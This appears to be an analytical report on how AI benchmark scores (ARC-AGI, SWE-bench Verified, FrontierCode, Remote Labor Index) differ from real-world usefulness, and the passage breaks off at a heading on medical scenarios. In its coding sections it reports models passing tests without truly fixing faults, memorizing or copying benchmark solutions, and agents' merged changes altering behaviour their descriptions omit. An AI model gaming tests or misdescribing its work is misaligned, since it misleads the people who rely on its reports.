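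| Date | Model | On sale | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 runs | No | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 runs | No | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | Yes | 53% | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Yes | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 93% | $1.88 |

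Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro came within a point of the smaller record at about a fiftieth of the cost, according to a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The post also lists a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think as equalling the larger record at a presumed $44 a puzzle.

GPT-5.2 Pro passed both records on 11 December 2025, nine days less than a year after ARC Prize announced them. Developers could buy it that day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). Other products may have passed the smaller record sooner, so the delay was at most a year. On the same benchmark, the discount from the larger record had fallen from 39% to minus 3%.

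OpenAI also announced that the cost had fallen about 390-fold. ARC Prize's own figures, which Vahdati and colleagues cite for GPT-5.2 Pro, agree: $4,560 divided by $11.64 is 392. But the larger figure is an estimate. The preview never had a price, so ARC Prize borrowed the price of a later product, o3-pro, at $80 per million tokens. The large run used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 puzzles:

5,700 million tokens × $80 per million ÷ 100 puzzles = $4,560 per puzzle

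An earlier estimate used the price of a different model, o1-pro, and was far higher. The forum post still lists the six-run preview at $200 a puzzle, but ARC Prize now lists the same run at $26. The choice of record matters even more than the choice of price. GPT-5.2 Pro cost a little less than half as much as the six-run preview, though it also scored 15 points higher.

Vahdati and colleagues argue that most of the 390-fold saving came from making fewer parallel runs, not from more efficient reasoning. The prices support only the first part of this claim. At OpenAI's rate of $168 per million output tokens, the $11.64 that GPT-5.2 Pro cost per puzzle buys about 69,000 tokens. Assuming that the bill covers all of its computation, the model used little more on a whole puzzle than the roughly 56,000 tokens the preview used in a single run.

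But fewer runs should have lowered the score. The preview lost 12 points when its runs were cut from 1,024 to six, yet GPT-5.2 Pro used less than the six-run preview and beat the record, so the newer model must have been better at these puzzles. Part of the improvement may come from training data that resembled the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues think this form of contamination affects recent models even when the test puzzles stay private.

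Costs continued to fall. Vahdati and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a cheap and fast model, scored 84.7%, well above the smaller record, at $0.17 a puzzle. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% at both high and maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Once a benchmark is this close to solved, customers lose nothing on it by choosing high effort over maximum.

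Unlike the thirty-metre copper wire, the preview's huge computing budget became unnecessary on ARC-AGI-1 within a year, because models improved. A buyer choosing a product in April 2025 still needed to discount the record score, but one planning a purchase for 2026 would have done better to expect products to match it a year after it was set.

One benchmark is weak evidence for a general rule about delays, and the Olympiad cannot easily provide another case. Its problems and solutions became public in July 2025, so a later product that solves them may have been trained on the answers. Epoch AI had the same difficulty with the 2024 problems. A fair comparison would need to test both the gold version and the product on new problems of equal difficulty.

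In original research, it is even harder to tell when a product has matched an internal model. Once a new proof by a company's unreleased model is in print, a product can't match that achievement by producing the same proof. Customers can still use the proof. Products also contribute to research. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a proof for an open question in statistical learning theory, in a narrow setting, and that the researchers verified it. But success on one problem does not show that a product is as capable as an internal model that solved a different one.

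Even when the matching model is on sale, most people may not be using it at the setting that earned the score. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 Pro in a research environment at the highest effort available to developers, and it warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. The launch began with paid plans. Chollet and colleagues cite an estimate from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that about 7% of free ChatGPT users had ever tried its "thinking" mode.

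## Can a laboratory test understate a shipped system?

A laboratory test can understate a shipped system when the tester runs the model with worse settings than the product uses. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark nearly tripled when the company switched on two settings that it uses in its products. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, showed the opposite pattern and did worse after release than in its demonstration.

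### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games from ARC Prize, the foundation that tested o3 on grid puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action per turn, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to discover both by trying things. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

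According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

The scoring rewards economy as well as success. For each level that an AI system completes, it receives

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. A system that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The 1.15 limits the credit for beating the human figure. An unfinished level scores zero.

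Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A player who completes the first three levels at the human pace gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A player who takes twice as many actions to complete the same three gets 10%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games, not the percentage of games won. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

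ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and tests commercial models on 55 others, which it calls the semi-private set. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so a score from one set should not be compared with a score from the other. (ARC Prize's paper calls the public games easier, while ARC Prize's testing policy calls them harder.)

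### What the original harness discarded

The rules of the games leave the tester many choices. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists some of them, including whether the model sees each grid as an image or as symbols, what it keeps in memory, and which tools it has. ARC Prize chose a bare harness with no tools and a prompt of five short sentences.

GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it replies. It might reason at length to figure out that one key rotates a block, then reply with an action and a brief note. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the test harness kept the reply and discarded the reasoning. On the next turn, the model had its earlier moves and notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every action.

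The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit within the limit. People need about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game called vc33, so a model playing at that pace would lose the level's first grids before finishing it.

OpenAI's two settings address these two losses. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so on turn 20 the model can still read what it worked out on turn 3. Compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The summary loses some detail, but it can keep facts that the original harness would eventually have deleted, such as which key rotates the block.

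With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The drop in tokens is plausible because the model no longer used most of its reasoning to rediscover the rules. OpenAI gives no score for either setting alone, so how much each contributed is unknown.

OpenAI ran the test itself and had a commercial interest in a higher score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI's figure came from the public games and Anthropic's from the semi-private ones, so the two scores do not show which model was better. The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol's two runs is sounder because both used the same games.

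### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize provided stronger evidence in September, when it tested OpenAI's next model on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also retains the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

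Those two results come from different levels of reasoning effort. The table compares the harnesses at each level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness | Gap in points | Standard cost | Provider's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
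| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Reasoning effort hardly affected Astra's score on the provider's harness, but on the standard one, the score at maximum effort was more than three times the score at low effort. This is probably because a model that reasons for longer can reconstruct more of the game on each turn, which partly makes up for lost memory. A tester who used only the standard harness would wrongly conclude that Astra needs a lot of computation to play these games.

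The result for no reasoning effort does not fit this explanation, because it is twice the result for low effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance may account for some of the difference. The 80-point gap at low effort is therefore less trustworthy than the general pattern, which holds at all six levels.

The provider's harness produced better scores for less money. It cost a third less than the standard harness at maximum effort and 60% less at medium effort. By contrast, o3's record depended on more computation than customers would pay for. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that any developer can use the features behind Astra's higher score.

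Many readers nonetheless got a misleading impression of how fast the models had improved. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%, and news outlets compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

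### Later models

The gap between the standard and provider harnesses persisted in the autumn. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on the provider's. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on the standard harness, at 81.2%.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. The score presumably comes from the provider's harness, as do the scores in the same list for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The ratio in the table below is the provider-harness score divided by the standard score.

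| Model | Games | Standard harness | Provider's harness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% | 2.88 |
| GPT-6 Astra, best scores | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% | 1.59 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% | 1.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% | 1.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% | 1.20 |

Astra's ratio fell between September and November. Its score on the provider's harness was already 99.9% and could hardly rise, so any improvement on the standard harness would narrow the gap. The fall therefore doesn't show that the harness had become less important.

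The choice of harness also changes the ranking. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by two on the provider's. Two points is a small difference for single runs, so the two models are probably about equally good at these games when each has its usual memory.

### Fair comparison or realistic settings?

ARC Prize had a good reason to start with a minimal harness. It wants to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks, and a more elaborate harness can contain the answers. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made.

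Less blatant help can also distort a score. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the others. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that gains from such engineering reflect the skill of the people who built the harness and do not carry over to new games. Using the same interface for all models removes this advantage and makes comparisons simpler.

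OpenAI replies that the minimal harness tests its models in a state that users of ChatGPT and Codex never encounter. The company trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning as the conversation continues. It recommends comparing models using the same settings as its products.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings, provided that they weren't designed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer whose software uses the model through its API can switch them on. He acknowledged that this would mean testing companies under different settings, but considered that acceptable if the settings and costs were reported clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

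Chollet's distinction is the right one for a buyer. A hint about how the games work is no use to an accountant, whereas a setting that preserves the model's plan helps with any long task. The minimal harness is still useful for comparing models with the same limited memory, but it penalises some companies' models far more than others. It lowered Gemini 4 Argon's score by 48 points and Fable 5.2's by about 17.

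Not every product built on the model uses the provider's settings. OpenAI advises developers to move from Chat Completions, an older interface, to a newer one that makes it easy to retain reasoning. A firm whose customer-service agent still uses the old interface may be running something closer to ARC Prize's standard harness, so the lower score could be more realistic for its customers.

### Still a laboratory

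Both harnesses were used on games that ARC Prize designed, with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says the benchmark does not represent the complexity of the real world. The ratios in the table above therefore compare one laboratory result with another. If the 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol were a field result, the discount would be minus 188%, but the score did not come from customers' work. There is also no field figure on the same measure, because it compares the number of actions taken with that of a game's median player, and workplaces do not record this.

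In any case, GPT-6 Astra's improvement on the games may be a poor guide to how much it improved at other work. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, the same as its predecessor. Astra did better on long office-type tasks but worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value.

ARC-AGI-3 shows that moving from a test configuration to a product's configuration can raise performance on the same tasks. The final discount is negative only if that gain exceeds what the product then loses on its customers' own tasks, and the loss could easily be larger.

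### What testers have not yet brought out

The same problem affects any test that depends on elicitation. A score shows what one tester got out of a model with one configuration. If the test was sound, the model can do at least that well under those conditions, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it cannot do better. The 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 was accurate for that run but far below what the model could do, since it later nearly mastered the same game.

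Users have more opportunity than testers to find a better configuration. ARC Prize protects its test by refusing to let companies use its evaluations for repeated tuning, but a business can adjust its own agent every week. Outside engineers have already gone beyond the two settings that OpenAI recommended. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's test, but TNW reports that it completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Alexis Fox and co-authors won a 2026 ARC Prize award for a method that keeps the complete history of a game and lets the model search it with code, so the model doesn't have to rely on a summary.

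GPT-6 Astra also played differently in a separate harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help. The distinction would matter less to a buyer, since a product can include the tools.

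Some of these improvements later become part of the model. ARC Prize gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason in steps before answering. Outside researchers first applied it to existing models, and OpenAI later built the idea into o1, a model that reasons without being asked. Testing the earlier models without this prompting would have missed an ability that users could already get by using it.

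The size of the understatement should depend on the task. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to learn everything during play, so deleting its reasoning hurts performance more than it would on most tasks. In ARC-AGI-1, the model receives a puzzle and returns an answer, so it has no earlier turns to remember. Long projects such as repairing a large program are more like ARC-AGI-3, and a harness with poor memory could seriously understate performance on them. A test of separate factual questions should be largely unaffected.

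Evidence from other benchmarks is thin. OpenAI says it previously saw low scores on a public benchmark because the tester's harness dropped reasoning messages, but it names neither the benchmark nor the scores. The figures for ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, come from OpenAI rather than an independent evaluator. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's published score from 5.5% to 11.5% after launching GPT-6 Astra. The higher score was achieved at a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI does not sell.

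Here the extra elicitation makes the laboratory result too high for customers, who would need to discount the revised score by 52%. The original score of 5.5% would have misled safety assessors, who want to know the most a model can do.

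## Does a passed test mean usable work?

Software maintainers who reviewed AI-written repairs that had passed a benchmark's tests rejected roughly half of them, even after an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency. This problem doesn't arise in the ARC-AGI-3 games, because their rules determine whether a player has finished a level. No such rule determines whether a repaired program or a floor plan is usable, so an automated grader can only approximate the judgement of the programmer or client who has to use it.

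### How SWE-bench Verified marks a repair

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a fault that somebody reported in a public Python project. A programmer proposed a change to the code, known as a pull request, and the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, merged it. The model gets the report and the code from just before the merge, and has to write its own repair.

The grader then runs tests, hidden from the model, to check that the fault is gone and nothing else has broken. If any test fails, the model fails the whole task, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

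The original programmer wrote or changed some of these tests to check one particular repair, which limits what they can catch. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that the grader runs only the test files that came with the original change. So a model's repair can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. The tests also don't check whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions or duplicates an existing function.

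Most of the tasks are small. Engineers who reviewed them estimated that an experienced colleague could finish 39% in less than 15 minutes and another 52% in less than an hour. The quickest repairs change five lines on average. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. This is a narrow sample of programming, but it should suit automated marking well, because a short repair to a clearly described fault leaves relatively little for a test to miss.

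### What four maintainers accepted

In March 2026, the research organisation METR compared the benchmark's grader with four real maintainers. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Apparently, 265 had passed the automated grader and 31 had failed it. METR used the failed ones only as a side check. In its main analysis, it assumed the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the grader.

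METR tried to make the reviews as normal as possible. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they usually review code, and either accepted each change or asked for corrections. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it, but they might have guessed, because AI code has recognisable patterns and they might have remembered some of the human changes. METR favoured the models by removing stray debugging files and telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. However, the maintainers lacked the automatic checks that normally run on a proposed change.

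The same maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes. Every one of these had gone into the project years before, yet the maintainers accepted only 68%, or about 32 of the 47. Reviewers disagree about style, and a project's standards change. A model that gets 34% of its changes past these reviewers is therefore doing better than it seems. METR adjusted for this by dividing by the human figure:

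Adjusted acceptance = observed acceptance ÷ human acceptance = 34% ÷ 68% = 50%

The automated grader needs no adjustment because all the human changes pass its tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These gaps and the 68% imply the average scores in the table.

| Standard | Average score | Gap | Discount |
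|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grader | about 58% | – | – |
| Maintainers, adjusted | about 33% | 24.2 points | 42% |
| Maintainers, unadjusted | about 23% | 34.9 points | 61% |

The adjusted figure is the better one for comparing models with people, but it depends on an assumption about the reviewers. Suppose a share g of changes is good, and reviewers accept 68% of the good ones and a share b of the bad ones. Observed acceptance, a, is then

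a = 0.68g + b(1 − g)

If reviewers never accept a bad change, b is zero and g is a ÷ 0.68, which is METR's adjustment. If they accept 10% of bad changes, an observed acceptance rate of 34% means that only 41% of the changes were good, so the adjustment's estimate of 50% is slightly too high.

A bigger difference favours the humans, because contributors to these projects usually get comments from a maintainer and revise their code before it is merged, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and expects that better prompts and harnesses would fix many of the faults. Since the 42% discount applies to first drafts, a firm whose programmers routinely send an agent's code back for correction should expect to lose less, though the corrections will take up its programmers' time.

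The gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one reviewer came from pytest, so it is unclear whether the project is harder for models or the reviewer was stricter.

### Bad style and broken code

METR sorted the rejections by their main cause. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere, and some passed the tests written for the fault without properly repairing it. In these last two groups, the grader passed code that did not work. Rejections for poor style don't show the same error, because the grader never checked style, and a user who wants a script for one afternoon may not care about it.

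The kinds of failure varied by model, which a test score alone would not show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more basic faults in code that had passed. They accepted hardly more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from 3.7 Sonnet, although more of Opus's failures were only matters of quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

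METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The adjusted scores were still only about half of the test scores.

The same verdicts produce a much larger discount when expressed as time horizons. METR often describes a model by its time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 when judged by the maintainers, a discount of 84%. Success falls only gradually as these tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate shortens the horizon a lot. The exact horizons are unreliable because the benchmark has few long tasks, but a quoted discount still needs to specify its unit, such as success rate or time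 horizon.

### Did the gap grow?

Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. If it were reliable, the discount for later models might be larger. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that led the field at release. For scikit-learn, the trend is reversed.

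*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post, used the same data to make a bolder claim, that models had not become better programmers for over a year. Its author fitted several lines to the acceptance rates, each time leaving out one model and predicting its result from the rest. A flat line predicted better than a rising one, with a squared error of 0.0100 compared with 0.0129.

Five models are too few to show that there was no improvement. When data points are few and noisy, a flat line often predicts best even if the true trend is upward. Commenters also objected that METR had mixed cheaper Sonnet models with flagship ones, and that the data stopped just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a clear improvement.

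Repeating the study with newer models would be more informative than analysing the old ones further. METR had not published a repeat by 16 November 2026, judging by *Notes*, its list of shorter studies. The 42% therefore describes models that were more than a year old by December 2026, which is a long time in this field.

### Maintainers write the marking scheme

The nearest substitute comes from Cognition, which sells the programming agent Devin. It paid open-source maintainers to write tasks from their own projects and define what they would merge. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. The company reports that its grader accepts bad work 81% less often than the grader of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified.

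FrontierCode combines tests with a weighted list of criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and the result is an average over five attempts. A score of 45% does not mean that maintainers would merge 45% of the changes, because an acceptable solution can still lose marks.

A second version followed in October 2026, with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports lower scores for all the models.

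| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models' scores were less than eight points apart on the older version and more than 21 apart on the newer one. A buyer who saw only the older scores might reasonably have picked the cheapest model. The drop in scores between versions cannot be used as a discount for stricter marking, because the tasks changed too. The reference solutions in version 2.0 alter 89% more lines of code on average. Cognition also sells a product in this market, so an independent repeat would be welcome.

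### After the merge

A maintainer's approval is only a prediction that the code will work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 AI-written changes after maintainers had merged them and compared them with human changes to the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the AI-written changes. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the AI-written ones would. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote about 70% of the fixes, so much of the extra repair work did not fall on people. But almost nothing visible at merge time indicated which changes would need fixing.

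Speed improvements are particularly easy to approve without checking. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which an agent was supposed to have made a program faster. Only 18 did so by the paper's criterion, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen changed the program's behavior in ways missing from their descriptions.

In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with these changes also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown whether the change had worked. In this small sample, the discount from merged changes to delivered speedups was 40%.

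### Tests that reject good work

Automated graders also reject some correct work. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified by having engineers remove faulty tasks. In early 2026, it re-examined tasks its models still failed, selecting 138 that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required one particular implementation. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. A model that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails before its code is tested.

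Another 18.8% had tests for things the description left out. One task came from a pull request that repaired three faults in `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy. The description covers only one of the faults, but the tests check all three. OpenAI's models often repaired the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI audited. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. That is still more than the 5–10% Brand and Denain estimated the year before from a smaller check of 40 unsolved tasks.

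METR's own check suggests that the problem is minor. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change in only one. But METR did not pick these changes at random, and a model can fail a flawed task through its own mistakes. Even if every flawed task had a working repair that the tests rejected, and maintainers would have accepted these repairs as often as those that passed, much of METR's gap would remain. Adjusted acceptance would rise from 33% to about 43%, and the discount would fall from 42% to about a quarter.

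The audit also found that some scores were too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and its own model could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. The models had evidently been trained on this material, which would not help with a company's private code.

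OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then also audited that benchmark and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and engineers found 249 (34.1%) in a separate review.

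Some of those tasks were too strict and some too lenient. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. If about 30% of tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

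So some errors raise a score on either benchmark and others lower it, by amounts that depend on the model. Strict tests penalise a model that solves the problem in its own way, while a model that remembers the original repair has an advantage.

### Freelance work and a professional's standard

Few jobs outside programming come with tests, so the Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, relies on human judgement instead. Its 240 projects are paid jobs that freelancers had completed on the website Upwork, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours.

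In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an AI agent receives a client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare the result with what a freelancer delivered for the same project. They decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%) at the launch in October 2025. Evaluators judged 46% of the failures poor in quality and 36% incomplete, with some projects counted under both. Videos stopped early, files were missing, and a house changed shape from one drawing to the next.

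By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had completed 16.1% of the freelance projects it was tested on. That figure covers only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the test was complete, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the rate on the full set as 15.8%, or 38 projects.

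Part of this sixfold rise came from better test conditions. At the launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety ran the models in Claude Code and Codex and also enabled them to operate graphical software. Each agent had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client might, and the first one revised it, whereas METR's models had no such help.

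| Agent | Set-up | Budget per project | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Launch | $30 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | – | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex with critic | $50 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code with critic | $50 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code with critic | $150 | 15.8% | 38 |

The cleanest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which used the same harness. Fable 5, the newer model, completed 18 more projects, over half of the total rise of 32. It had three times the budget, but mainly because it costs more per token, so the model probably accounts for most of the 18-project difference. The remaining rise of 14 was from Manus to Opus 4.8, which differed in model, harness and budget. The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improved results but doesn't say by how much, and no model has results for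 both the old set-up and the new one.

### An automated client

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. People had graded the same work, so the trial isolates the effect of changing the grader. The researchers tuned the judge on four earlier agents until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models.

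| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly overstated how much work they could do. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Discovering this requires inspecting the 3D file in the right program. AI agents are still poor at operating such software, so the judge had the same weakness as the models it was grading.

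This is also a reason to treat METR's 42% with caution. The judge's scores needed no discount for the agents used to tune it, but a discount of more than half for their successors. A correction measured on one generation of models may be badly wrong for the next, even when the tasks and the grader stay the same.

### Evaluators and clients

The people who commissioned these 240 projects never saw the AI versions. Trained evaluators judged on their behalf, and a real client might decide differently. Someone who paid $200 for a logo might accept a slightly worse one for $5, which the index would count as a failure. Another client might reject work that the evaluators passed, because it did not suit a taste that the brief never mentioned. The index also excludes jobs that depend on direct contact with the client, so it does not measure how well an agent responds to requests for changes.

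The index's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go with real usefulness, but note that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score would not mean that an agent could take over a whole profession. The index replaces the automated grader with human judgement but keeps many other laboratory conditions.

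Scale Labs' leaderboard lists no model newer than Fable 5, so it cannot show how the models of autumn 2026 would do. Epoch AI tested some of those models that November on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's own index of benchmark results. Epoch AI is only one small employer with demanding standards, but it needed the work it was judging.

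## What happens to the result when ordinary people use the system?

Members of the public who asked an AI model for help in identifying an illness did much worse than the same model did alone, and worse than people who relied on web searches and what they already knew. In the tests of software repairs and freelance projects, evaluators judged what the model delivered. In studies of people using a model, the user gives the final answer, which can be wrong even when the model's was right. People leave out facts, misread replies and ignore good advice. They also spend time checking the model's answers, which can use up the time the model saved.

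### Ten medical scenarios

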